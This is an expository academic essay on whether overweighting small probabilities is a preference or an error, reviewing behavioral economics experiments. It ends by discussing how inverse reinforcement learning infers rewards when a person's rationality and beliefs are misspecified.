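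### Measuring weights where the odds are known

Another approach is to measure how people weight stated odds and see whether that predicts what they do when nobody states the odds. *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2018) did this with a nationally representative panel of Americans. In an online survey, people chose between sure amounts and lotteries with known chances, and could win real money. The researchers used these choices to calculate how strongly each person overweighted small chances and underweighted large ones. On average, people valued a 5 percent chance of winning at more than its expected payoff.

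They compared this measure with the stocks people owned. A single company's stock resembles a longshot more than a broad fund does, because it has a small chance of a very large gain. Among people who owned stocks or stock funds, the average share of that money held in individual companies was 45 percent, and people whose weighting was one standard deviation stronger held 12.7 percentage points more. They also tended to pick companies whose returns were lopsided like a lottery ticket's. The extra risk was equivalent to losing $2,504 a year in expected returns for the average stockholder, but $351 for the median one.

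Stronger weighting also made people more likely to own no stocks at all. Probability weighting can explain both this choice, the safest, and one of the riskiest, because it magnifies the small chance of a market-wide crash as well as the small chance that one company will soar. General risk aversion would not explain both choices.

Dimmock and colleagues conclude that the weighting reflects preferences rather than poor understanding of probability. The weighting was, if anything, slightly stronger among people with more education, better numerical reasoning and more financial knowledge. Its link with stockholding was similar among college graduates, among people who made no mistakes on the numerical questions, and among those who knew that one company's stock is usually riskier than a fund.

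The link between how people weight stated odds and which stocks they hold is good evidence that false beliefs are not the only reason for buying lottery-like stocks. If portfolios depended only on mistaken forecasts, people's weighting of stated odds should not predict them. But the link is a correlation, and people who overweight known chances may also be too hopeful about particular companies. Dimmock and colleagues controlled for general optimism but did not report what each investor expected from each stock.

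Their case for calling the weighting a preference is weaker. It is evidence against ignorance of probability, but a person can pass a numeracy test and still misjudge what a gamble is worth, as Dev did at the track.

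## Is the weighting of known odds a preference or an error?

Ben and Dev both know the odds on their 49/1 horse, but Ben cares about how the chances are spread, while Dev misjudges what the bet is worth. One way to tell them apart is to remove the risk. If the bet paid its average return for certain, Ben would have no reason to value it at any other amount, but Dev could still misjudge its value.

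Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this idea by asking people to value sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 10 boxes held $25 each and the other 90 were empty. In the lottery version, people would receive the contents of one box drawn at random, which gave them a 10 percent chance of $25. In the version Oprea calls a mirror, they would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which was $2.50 for certain.

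Oprea used a price list to measure how much each person valued the set. Each row offered a choice between the set and a sure amount, which rose by $1 a row. Someone who switched to the sure amount only at $5 had turned down $3 and $4. That could reflect a taste for long odds if the set was a lottery, but if it was a mirror, the person had turned down a sure $4 for a sure $2.50.

The 184 people in the main experiment overvalued lotteries with a 10 or 25 percent chance of $25 and undervalued those with a 75 or 90 percent chance, as the usual weighting function predicts. They also gave too much weight to unlikely losses and too little to likely ones. They valued the mirrors in almost the same way, with a distortion about 97 percent as strong as in the lotteries over these eight gambles.

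The results changed little when Oprea used four boxes instead of 100 to make the arithmetic easier. Among university students playing for five times the stakes, the distortion was smaller in both lotteries and mirrors, and its strength in mirrors was about 82 percent of that in lotteries.

### From mirrors to mistakes

Oprea concludes that the weighting of stated odds is in large part a mistake. This follows from the experiment only if misvaluing a mirror is a mistake and people understood that mirrors involved no risk. It also requires that whatever made them misvalue mirrors makes them weight the chances in lotteries too, and that a choice with that cause does not count as a preference.

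Few people dispute that misvaluing a mirror is a mistake, since it loses them money and there is no risk to enjoy or avoid. The dispute is over whether participants understood the mirrors. Before the task, they answered questions about 50 boxes that held $16 each and 50 that held nothing. A mirror of these boxes pays $8 for certain, so anyone who answered that it had a 50 percent chance of paying $16 was treating it as a lottery. In a 2025 reanalysis, Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu pointed out that 75 percent of the participants had made at least one error on these questions. Among the remaining quarter, the median value of each mirror was at or near the correct amount, but the median values of the lotteries still showed the usual distortion.

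Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replies that the median does not show the remaining errors. The mean values of the mirrors were still distorted in that quarter of the sample, and about three-quarters of the departures from the correct amount were in the direction prospect theory predicts. He also argues that the questions were meant to teach the rules. People had to correct each wrong answer before going on, and the error rate fell by more than half over the course of the questions. Only 10 percent of people consistently answered the mirror questions as if they were about lotteries.

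Both calculations can be right, since many careful people valued the mirrors correctly and a sizable minority did not. If so, the typical careful person weighted the chances in lotteries without making the same mistake in mirrors. Oprea offers a possible explanation. A 2019 experiment by Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa suggested that risk makes a problem harder even when the calculation is the same, so someone could value a mirror correctly and still misjudge the lottery. This explanation may be correct, but the mirrors provide no evidence for it.

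Oprea bases the claim that distortions in valuing mirrors and lotteries share a cause mainly on differences between people. Those who misvalued mirrors most in the direction of prospect theory also tended to show the largest distortions in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea reports that the correlation is about as strong among people who made no errors on the questions. 75 percent of participants also said they used the same or mostly similar strategies for both.

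The correlation fits Oprea's account, but it could also arise because people's preferences over lotteries affect their choices in mirrors. Some people may have a real taste for long odds and apply it to mirrors, either because they confuse mirrors with lotteries or because a gut reaction is easier than a calculation. Those with the strongest taste would then show the largest distortions in both, which would produce the same correlation. In that case, only their choices in mirrors would be mistakes.

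Peter Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can show the same distortions in choices without risk, but argues that a risk preference is still a preference even if it shares a cause with other preferences. Kahneman and Tversky based prospect theory partly on how people perceive brightness, loudness and temperature, so they would have expected similar patterns in riskless choices. They also wrote that departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences."

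Part of this dispute is over the meaning of "preference". Oprea uses the word only for a ranking that should count when judging a person's welfare. Wakker uses it as economists usually do, for any ranking that a person's choices reveal, sensible or not. Both regard the weighting as irrational. They disagree about whether the mirrors undermine prospect theory as a description of behavior, and Wakker is right that they do not, because a theory can accurately describe how people choose even if they choose badly. But Oprea's narrower meaning is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to respect Ben's bet, because that decision requires knowing about Ben's welfare.

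### How a blurred number inflates a small chance

If weighting known odds is a mistake, it is a systematic one. Random slips in arithmetic would make people overvalue a small chance about as often as they undervalued it. Theories of cognitive noise explain why the errors tend to go in one direction.

They assume that the mind registers numbers imprecisely, even printed ones. A stated chance of 10 percent might register as 5 percent on one occasion and 20 percent on another. Because the impression is imprecise, the mind combines it with an expectation of what chances are usually like, and its estimate falls between the impression and a typical value. The less precise the impression, the closer the estimate is to the typical value.

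Suppose that the chances a person encounters average 40 percent, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and that the person's impressions miss the stated chance with a standard deviation of 15 points. The most accurate way to combine them gives the impression a weight of 30²/(30² + 15²), or 0.8, and the average a weight of 0.2. A stated chance of 10 percent then becomes, on average,

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 percent.

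By the same calculation, a 90 percent chance becomes 80 percent. A 10 percent chance of $25 seems worth $4 instead of $2.50, and a 90 percent chance seems worth $20 instead of $22.50. The person has no preference for long odds, and would make the same errors with a mirror whose proportions were equally hard to take in.

Noise explains why people overweight small chances, but predicting by how much requires further assumptions about the scale on which the mind registers them. In this example, a 1 percent chance becomes 8.8 percent, far more than the roughly 1.6 percent that fits win bets at American racetracks. If the mind instead registers the logarithm of the odds, the same mixture turns 1 percent into about 2.3 percent.

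Khaw, Li and Woodford built a model of this kind, in which every departure from risk-neutral bids for lotteries comes from adapting optimally to noise. The amount of noise it requires is consistent with the errors people make when they judge numbers and probabilities in other settings. This is important evidence, because a noise level chosen only to fit lottery choices could explain almost any pattern in those choices.

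Related models produce the pattern in different ways. In *Risk Perception* (Netzer, Robson and colleagues, 2024), a mind with limited capacity does best by sampling unlikely events more often than they occur. *A hierarchical Bayesian framework for the classical patterns of risk preferences* (Joffily and van de Laar, 2026) derives the pattern from people's prior beliefs about probabilities and outcomes, without a weighting function.

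This kind of adaptation is not obviously an error. Oprea and Woodford (2026), in *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise*, point out that the resulting biases may be optimal given how imprecisely the mind represents information. In the example, pulling impressions toward 40 percent makes the person more accurate on average. But the stated chance was exact, so a calculator using it directly would have been more accurate still.

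Noise should also affect some people more than others. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber measured how unsure people were about their own decisions and found that less certain people responded less to changes in the stated chance. We would expect this if their impressions were less precise and so moved further toward the middle. Later experiments by Bernheim and others are less favorable to the idea. Low confidence went with weaker responses to changes in the task when there was no risk, but with stronger responses when there was.

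The way researchers ask the question also matters. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) models apparent weighting as a result of the difficulty of comparing a lottery with a list of sure payments. The model predicts much less weighting when people choose between just two options, as earlier experiments found. It also predicts that a different kind of list can reverse the pattern. Someone who values a 10 percent chance of $25 at $4 should answer 10 percent when asked what chance of $25 is worth $4. A risk-neutral person would answer 16 percent. But if the difficulty of comparing pulls answers toward the middle of a list of chances, people will answer more than 16 percent and seem to underweight small chances. Earlier studies found inconsistencies of this kind between the two questions.

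A stable preference like Ben's cannot explain why the weight on a chance depends on the list, so at least some of the weighting in price-list experiments is probably an error. But betting on a horse is more like making a direct choice than filling in a price list, and the pattern is weaker in direct choices.

### Three tests for error, three verdicts

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive attempt to separate errors from preferences, with seven experiments covering more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. It calls a choice improvable if the person would have chosen differently with the same information and goals but a perfect ability to find the best option. This definition ignores whether a mental shortcut was worth the effort it saved, so a choice based on blurred impressions can be improvable even if the person did as well as they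 could.

The risky tasks offered a choice between a sure amount and a chance of $30. In half of them, the sure amount was $1 more than the gamble's average payoff, and in the other half it was $1 less. A risk-neutral person would therefore take the sure amount half the time. People took it about three-quarters of the time, a pattern economists call small-stakes risk aversion.

Other tasks multiplied both chances by 0.2, so a choice between a sure $25 and an 80 percent chance of $30 became a choice between a 20 percent chance of $25 and a 16 percent chance of $30. As in Prelec's example of the sure $100,000, expected utility requires the same choice in both cases. But people chose the safer option about 15 percentage points less often after the scaling, a pattern called the common ratio effect.

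Probability weighting can explain this reversal. With linear utility and Prelec's function at an α of 0.65, an 80 percent chance of $30 is worth a sure $20.60, so the person takes the sure $25. When both probabilities are divided by five, the 16 percent chance of $30 is worth as much as a 20 percent chance of $26.60, so the person chooses it over a 20 percent chance of $25.

Bernheim and colleagues used three tests to ask whether these two patterns were improvable. In one, people wrote down the chances and payments of each option before choosing, and the researchers treated a choice as unreliable if the person got these facts wrong. People made errors for only 11 percent of the risky options. When they got the facts right, they took the sure amount more often (75 percent of the time, versus 67 percent when they got them wrong) and showed a larger common ratio effect. By this test, neither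 pattern comes from misunderstanding.

In another test, people rated their confidence after each choice from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted ratings below 50 as a sign of error. People took the safer option in 43 percent of these low-confidence choices and in 78 percent of the rest. The common ratio effect reversed in the low-confidence choices. By this test, people choose the safer option deliberately and are more likely to be making an error when they gamble.

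The remaining test resembled Oprea's mirrors. The researchers replaced the 80 percent chance of $30 with a payment of 0.8 × $30, so people only had to pick the larger of two sure amounts. By this test both patterns are errors, because people still showed them, choosing the plain dollar amount 64 percent of the time when 50 percent would have been correct.

### Why the verdicts conflict

The confidence test fails because people often felt unsure for reasons other than having decided poorly. Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 more people to explain their doubts. For risky choices, the top-rated reason suggested a poor decision, such as not understanding the options, in only 22 percent of cases. In half of the cases, the top-rated reason was that the chosen option might not pay off. Someone who backs a 49/1 horse can be quite sure of wanting the bet and still not feel confident, because the horse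 will probably lose.

The riskless test has a different problem, which became clear when the researchers made it more obvious that there was no risk. The table shows how often people chose the safe option, or its riskless counterpart, and the size of the common ratio effect in percentage points. Always choosing the larger payment, or the larger average payment, would produce a rate of 50 percent and a common ratio effect of zero.

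| Conditions | Safe option, risky tasks | "Safe" option, riskless tasks | Common ratio effect, risky tasks | Same effect, riskless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main design | 76% | 64% | 17 | 14 |
| People wrote down the facts before choosing | 74% | 55% | 15 | 6 |
| Reminder that there was no risk | 77% | 56% | 14 | 8 |
| Presentation like Oprea's | 78% | 60% | 14 | 4 |
| Presentation like Oprea's, with the reminder | 76% | 53% | 10 | 2 |
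| Presentation like Oprea's, people with no quiz errors | 81% | 49% | 16 | 0 |

Clearer instructions largely removed the patterns from the riskless tasks, but the patterns remained in the risky ones. If one mistake caused the patterns in both, they should have weakened in both. The last row is the strongest evidence against the argument from mirrors, because people who understood the riskless tasks showed no bias in them but were as cautious as other participants in the risky tasks. Bernheim and colleagues add that an independent experiment by George Wu, which used a similar reminder, supports their finding.

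They also tested Oprea's suggestion that quiz errors mostly reflect low effort. If so, people who made no errors should show weaker patterns in risky tasks too. In these experiments, those people showed slightly stronger patterns, although Oprea had found the opposite in his own data. Corrective feedback did not remove the confusion. People who made errors on practice questions about riskless tasks were more likely to describe later riskless tasks as risky.

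Some of the remaining bias seems to come from people who doubted their own arithmetic. Another experiment varied which option required a calculation. When the second of two riskless payments was larger, people chose it 93 percent of the time if only the smaller payment required a calculation, but 84 percent if only the larger one did. Avoiding a calculation you don't trust is a little like avoiding risk, but this result doesn't show whether avoiding an actual gamble is a mistake.

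All this weakens the evidence that risky choices are errors, but it doesn't show that they are sound. Asking people to write down the facts missed a quarter of the objective mistakes in the riskless tasks, where little else could go wrong, and it probably misses more in risky ones. In 6 percent of the cases where someone faced both versions of a risky task, they took the gamble when the sure amount was higher and refused it when the sure amount was lower. Some of these people may have been close to indifferent, but the written facts flagged only a quarter of these cases.

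A choice can also combine a real preference with an error. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, estimate that on a common but fairly complex task, ignoring errors from inattention biases the median person's measured risk aversion by 50 percent.

The verdicts apply only partly to longshots. Taking a sure amount over a gamble is nearly the opposite of backing an unlikely horse. The common ratio effect was strongest for gambles that began with a high chance of winning and almost absent for those that began with a low one. No gamble against a sure amount had a chance of winning below 10 percent, although the scaled-down tasks went as low as 2 percent. These experiments are therefore better evidence about why people undervalue likely prizes than about why they overvalue unlikely ones. The problem with riskless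 comparisons still applies to longshots, because anyone who mistakes a mirror for a lottery will apply whatever taste for longshots they have to the mirror.

### Asking people whether they were wrong

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow. These included standard axioms of decision theory, such as independence, which the common ratio effect violates. Participants then chose among lotteries, and the researchers showed them where their choices broke a rule they had endorsed. Participants could change the choices, give up the rule, or leave the conflict unresolved. Many wanted to follow the axioms, and when their choices conflicted with an axiom, they often changed the choices.

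This is better evidence of error than a match with riskless tasks, because it uses the person's own standard and doesn't depend on an analogy. It is not conclusive, since people feel some pressure to remove a contradiction they are shown, and a rule can be more appealing in the abstract than in practice. But people who revise their choices after seeing the conflict differ from Ben, who would keep his bet after reflection.

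The method is hard to use on a single longshot bet, because one bet can't violate an axiom by itself. Ana, who loves large payoffs, could place it while following expected utility. Only a set of choices can conflict with independence, but the conflict does not show which choice was wrong. Someone who took the sure $25 and then gambled on the scaled-down version could become consistent by gambling both times or by choosing the safer option both times.

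### Does the standard curve hold up?

The debate so far assumes that people have a weighting curve of the usual shape. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Subproportionality and Risk-Tolerance/Risk-Aversion Properties* (Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger, 2025), a plan for a new experiment, argues that the evidence for this is narrow. Researchers have mostly asked people to choose between a gamble and a sure amount, or compared one such choice with a single scaled-down version of it. The curve should also predict choices between two gambles that are both unlikely to pay, the kind of choice bettors face.

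*What Do We Really Know About Risk Preferences for Binary Lotteries?* (Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger, 2026) reports 24,000 valuations from 800 people. Each question described a chance of winning $30 and a larger chance of winning a second prize, and asked how big the second prize would have to be for the two to be equally attractive. The table shows the average answers for six of the 189 combinations, alongside the predictions of Tversky and Kahneman's formula with γ = 0.61 and linear utility.

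| | Chance of $30 is 10% of the other chance | 50% of the other chance | 90% of the other chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral answer | $3.00 | $15.00 | $27.00 |
| Other prize is certain: average answer | $6.33 | $12.74 | $20.77 |
| Other prize is certain: standard curve | $5.60 | $12.60 | $21.40 |
| Other prize has a 1% chance: average answer | $8.69 | $14.98 | $20.46 |
| Other prize has a 1% chance: standard curve | $7.80 | $20.20 | $28.30 |

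The curve predicted the answers well when the other prize was certain, as in most earlier experiments, but it failed in two of the three cases where that prize had only a 1 percent chance. According to the curve, a 0.9 percent chance of $30 should be about as attractive as a 1 percent chance of $28.30, because it gives the two chances almost the same weight. People instead found a 1 percent chance of $20.46 just as attractive, so they were willing to give up $9.54 of the prize to raise their chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points.

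Across the experiment, whether people favored the longer shot depended mostly on how the two chances compared, much less on how small they were. A single weighting function has trouble fitting this pattern. When Farres and colleagues fitted a flexible one to all 189 averages, it gave a 10 percent chance a weight of less than 4 percent, so it no longer overweighted small chances.

These data still show overbetting on longshots. People treated a 1 percent chance of $30 as equal to a 10 percent chance of $6.68, more than twice the $3 that would make a risk-neutral person indifferent. A bettor with these attitudes would overpay for a horse with a 1 percent chance of winning when the alternative was a horse with a 10 percent chance. But between two longshots with nearly equal chances, the same bettor would lean toward the one more likely to win, which a general tendency to inflate small chances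 does not predict.

One way to describe this is to apply the weighting function to the ratio of the two chances instead of to each chance separately. Another is to leave the chances unchanged and give money an S-shaped utility curve. With the formulas that Farres and colleagues use, both descriptions predict exactly the same answers. So it is again ambiguous whether people are weighting the chances or valuing money nonlinearly, even in an experiment designed to map risk attitudes in detail.

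McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, propose a preference that could produce a similar pattern. They call it upside potential. A person values a chance q of winning x at

q × x + q² × κ(x),

where the first term is the average payoff and κ(x) is an extra value attached to winning x. Because the extra term contains the square of the chance, it matters most for likely prizes. If κ is S-shaped, the person favors the longer shot when its chance is a small fraction of the other one and the likelier prize when the chances are close, however small both are.

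Noise is a simpler explanation. Sensible answers ranged from $0 to $30, so imprecise answers would tend toward the middle of that range. They would be too high when the right answer was $3 and too low when it was $27, regardless of the probabilities. People's answers were fairly imprecise, with a correlation of only 0.57 between their first and second answers to the same question. The main results held when Farres and colleagues removed the 95 people with the least reliable answers, so careless participants were not the only cause, although careful people can have imprecise impressions too.

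Noise can also distort tests of the common ratio effect that compare valuations. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) considers people whose α in Prelec's function varies between questions and is equally likely to fall on either side of expected utility. Comparing their valuations still gives a biased answer about whether they show the effect.

To test whether the weighting comes from a taste for upside potential or from noise, researchers could keep both prizes fixed and ask people to name the chance that makes the gambles equally attractive. If people have a stable taste for upside potential, their answers should imply the same risk attitudes as their earlier dollar valuations. If noise pulls answers toward the middle of the scale, the two sets of answers should imply different risk attitudes.

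## What does a preference learner infer when it assumes the wrong reason?

A system that learns from everyday choices usually has to assume whether a choice reflects a taste or an error, whereas a researcher can design an experiment to separate the two. If the assumption is wrong, the system may predict a person's choices perfectly and still act against that person's interests.

### Three assistants for one person

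Suppose an AI assistant has watched Eve choose among many gambles that each pay one prize or nothing. She always picks the gamble with the highest value of p × x², where p is the chance of winning and x is the prize in dollars. Ranking the gambles by √p × x would produce the same choices, so the assistant can't tell whether Eve knows the odds and has utility x², or has linear utility and treats each chance p as √p. If she treats p as √p, the assistant also can't tell whether that reflects her taste or a mistake.

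Now someone offers Eve a coin toss that pays $100 or $36, and the assistant has to choose for her between the toss and a sure amount. If her utility is x², the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100² + 0.5 × 36² = 5,648, the same as a sure $75.15. If she prefers to weight probabilities by their square root, she values the guaranteed $36 in full and gives the extra $64 a weight of √0.5, or 0.707, so the toss is worth $81.25 to her. If the weighting is a mistake and she wants the highest average payoff, the toss is worth $68.

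| What the assistant assumes | Value of the toss | Choice when offered a sure $72 | Choice when offered a sure $78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve knows the odds and has utility x² | $75.15 | Toss | $78 |
| Eve has a taste for weighting chances | $81.25 | Toss | Toss |
| Eve weights chances by mistake | $68.00 | $72 | $78 |

An assistant that treats Eve's weighting as a taste when it is a mistake turns down a sure $78 for a toss that pays $68 on average. If the weighting is a taste and the assistant corrects it, the assistant accepts $72 instead of a toss worth $81.25 to her.

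Letting Eve choose for herself would only partly solve the problem. If she took the sure $78, the assistant could rule out square-root weighting. If she chose the toss, it could rule out utility x², but it still wouldn't know whether her weighting was a taste or a mistake, because either would lead her to the same choice in every gamble.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers what a person wants and represents it as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined how much such a method can learn about someone whose rationality is unknown.

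They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes the person's biases. To make the learner's task as easy as possible, they assume it is given what the person would do in every situation. The learner must then infer which planner and reward function produced that behavior.

Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the observed behavior anyway. Eve's choices could come from a reward for money and a planner that distorts the odds, or from a flawless planner and a reward for picking the gamble with the highest weighted value.

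This ambiguity differs from the usual one in inverse reinforcement learning. Amin and Singh (2016), cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, show that watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments leaves only harmless ambiguity, such as the unit of reward. Watching more environments isn't enough when the person's rationality is also in doubt, as it is with Eve.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any pair that fits must generate the observed behavior, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behavior itself. But three useless explanations need only a few extra lines on top of that program:

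- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed script.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and maximizes reward perfectly.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always picks the action with the lowest reward.

These explanations are therefore among the simplest that fit. Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't reliably distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If Eve wants money and pursues it with a slight bias, an almost equally short program describes her as hating money and planning exactly backward.

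In the last step, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is more complicated than the useless ones. A sensible account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and behavior alone does not contain that information. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. In experiments Slovic and Tversky published in 1974, people differed on the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give the true explanation the shortest program.

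The result means that the answer to questions like Eve's depends on the learner's assumptions. It does not mean that reward inference must fail, because every practical learning system makes assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which rewards are plausible and what behavior counts as roughly rational. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions.

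One such assumption is that a choice is a mistake if the person reverses it after seeing the average payoffs. The assistant could then show Eve the averages and see whether she reverses her choice. But a reversal would only be more behavior, which a learner with a different assumption could interpret as a change of taste.

### Fixing the beliefs to find the values

Economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices face the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods from economics and machine learning, compares the number of unknowns with the number of facts available from choices. Suppose a person faces 10 situations with two options in each. Complete data on their choices would provide 10 numbers, the probability of choosing the first option in each situation. By Rawat and Rust's formula, the person's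 rewards, patience and beliefs about where each action leads involve 211 unknowns.

Researchers usually remove most of these unknowns by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Chiappori and colleagues made this assumption about racetrack bettors. A learner that makes the same assumption will mistake Carla's false belief about the 49/1 horse for a love of large payoffs.

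Researchers can also assume the rewards and estimate the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues estimated what professional tennis players believe about their serves. Anderson's team assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, which is reasonable in professional tennis. A comparable assumption would be much harder to defend at a racetrack, where some people are paying for excitement.

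Good predictions do not show that a learner's assumptions are right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a learner with the wrong model of behavior still finds a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's own. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that when a model leaves out something that affected people's choices, the learned reward can reflect their beliefs and constraints as well as their preferences. For example, a driver who avoids a highway because they wrongly believe it is congested will look like someone who dislikes highways.

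A learned reward can still be useful when it reflects people's beliefs as well as their preferences. Rawat and Rust report that a model trained on 110 million Google Maps trips improved route recommendations by 16 to 24 percent. The reason drivers avoid a road may not matter much for recommending routes, but it would matter if the system had to decide whether to tell them that the traffic had cleared.

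### When small errors matter

Most reward learners allow for some irrationality by assuming that people are noisily rational, which means they choose an option with probability proportional to exp(β × value). Better options are more likely to be chosen, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in this model a learner can tolerate.

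A wrong value of β does no harm, because choices depend only on β multiplied by the rewards (*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If people's true β is half what the learner assumes, the learner infers rewards half as large as the real ones, and every course of action keeps its rank.

Skalse and Abate show that this is the only error the model tolerates if the learner must rank every course of action correctly. If the learner only has to identify the best one, the model also tolerates any pattern of mistakes in which people still choose the best action most often. Random slips usually fit this pattern. Longshot betting may not, because someone who consistently overweights small chances will choose the worse bet most of the time.

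Even a small error about what a person believes can make the model infer the wrong preferences. Suppose a winning bet gives someone a reward of 101 and a losing bet gives −99. The person thinks the chances are even, expects 0.5 × 101 − 0.5 × 99 = 1, and bets. A learner that assumes the person puts the chance of winning at 49 percent calculates 0.49 × 101 − 0.51 × 99 = −1 for the same rewards. It predicts that someone with these rewards would probably refuse the bet, so after seeing the person bet, it rates their true rewards as unlikely.

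Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all courses of action the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. If the learner's probabilities differ at all from the ones a person uses, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. But this is the worst case. In the example, a one-point error matters because the win and the loss nearly cancel out. It would matter much less if the person expected to gain 50.

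Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) begin *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* with a negative result but reach a more hopeful conclusion. For any set of observed actions, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose rewards are very different from those the learner infers. This person's behavior differs from the learner's model only at the actions in the data, and real people are unlikely to differ from a model in that way.

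Hong and colleagues then assume log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Under this condition, the average squared error in the inferred rewards is at most a constant multiple of the error in the model of behavior, so a better model of people lowers this limit.

For false beliefs, the guarantee can be very weak. Hong and colleagues' formula limits the error in the model of behavior to

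2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in beliefs) / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the value of a reward one step in the future relative to the same reward now. Suppose there are two actions, the largest reward is 1, and the person misjudges a chance by one percentage point, which counts as an error of 0.02 because the opposite chance is also wrong. If γ is 0.5, the limit is 0.32. If γ is 0.99, it is 800, which is too large to be informative. The actual error may be far smaller, but the formula doesn't promise that it will be when people plan far ahead.

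In simulations, Hong and colleagues gave artificial agents false beliefs about how often their moves would go wrong. Small errors in the learner's model of the agents' behavior led to small errors in the inferred rewards. Hong and colleagues also collected data from 10 people playing a spacecraft landing game. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. The inferred reward became more accurate as the learner's model came closer to how these people played.

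Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues compare reward functions by their parameters, which can be close even when the functions lead to very different behavior. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best and don't establish when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that log-concavity fails in a simple navigation problem.

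The results are compatible, because Hong and colleagues studied much easier cases. In the spacecraft game, the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, so a false belief could distort only one number. Eve's assistant has to learn a whole utility function, so there are many more ways for a mistake about the odds to look like a preference.

### Learning attitudes to risk along with rewards

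Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by estimating a person's attitude to risk and their rewards together. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extends a method that Majumdar and others proposed the same year. Both groups assume that a person considers a set of possible probabilities for each event and prepares for the worst of them. The set contains only the true probabilities if the person is risk-neutral, and every possible probability if they are as cautious as possible. The learner estimates the set from the person's behavior.

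They tested the method on 10 people in a driving simulator. Each person had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car in front randomly chose one of four maneuvers. The learner trained on one minute of driving and predicted the next. On average, its errors in predicting the distance between the cars were about 11 percent smaller than those of a learner that assumed everyone was risk-neutral. The improvement ranged from 3 percent for one driver to 22 percent for another, who stayed about six car lengths behind. That driver acted as if the car in front would brake between 50 and 85 percent of the time, when the true figure was 30 percent.

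The two learners inferred different goals for another driver. The risk-neutral learner put 2.5 times as much weight on not getting too close as the risk-sensitive learner did, and just over a third as much on not falling behind. It apparently treated the driver's caution as a difference in goals. The driver's true goals are unknown, but the risk-sensitive learner predicted the driving better, and its distance errors were about 13 percent smaller.

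The experiment can't show why people braked early. Singh and colleagues did not tell participants how often the car in front would brake, so the driver who acted as if that car were likely to brake may have believed it was. The researchers acknowledge that the risks may have been known or unknown to participants, depending on how much they learned while practicing. The estimation method finds the probabilities that fit a person's behavior, which could represent a belief, a taste or an error.

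The method also excludes the usual longshot bettor, because it requires people to value a bundle of bets at no less than the sum of its parts. Suppose that 10 horses are evenly matched and a ticket on the winner pays $1. With linear utility and Prelec's weighting function at an α of 0.65, a person values each ticket at about 18 cents, and the 10 tickets separately at a total of $1.79. But the full set always pays exactly $1, so no set of probabilities in Singh and colleagues' model can produce these valuations.

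*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) uses a formula from prospect theory that can represent both caution and a love of risk. The formula measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and raises each to a power. If the power for gains is above 1, the modeled person seeks risk when there is something to win. The paper demonstrates the method on a navigation problem and on a model of ride-sharing passengers that uses a company's prices and travel times. Because the formula transforms the outcomes, a learner using it would tend to attribute longshot betting to a love of large payoffs. The paper notes that with only two possible events, the model can also represent distorted probabilities, so it has the same ambiguity as win bets.

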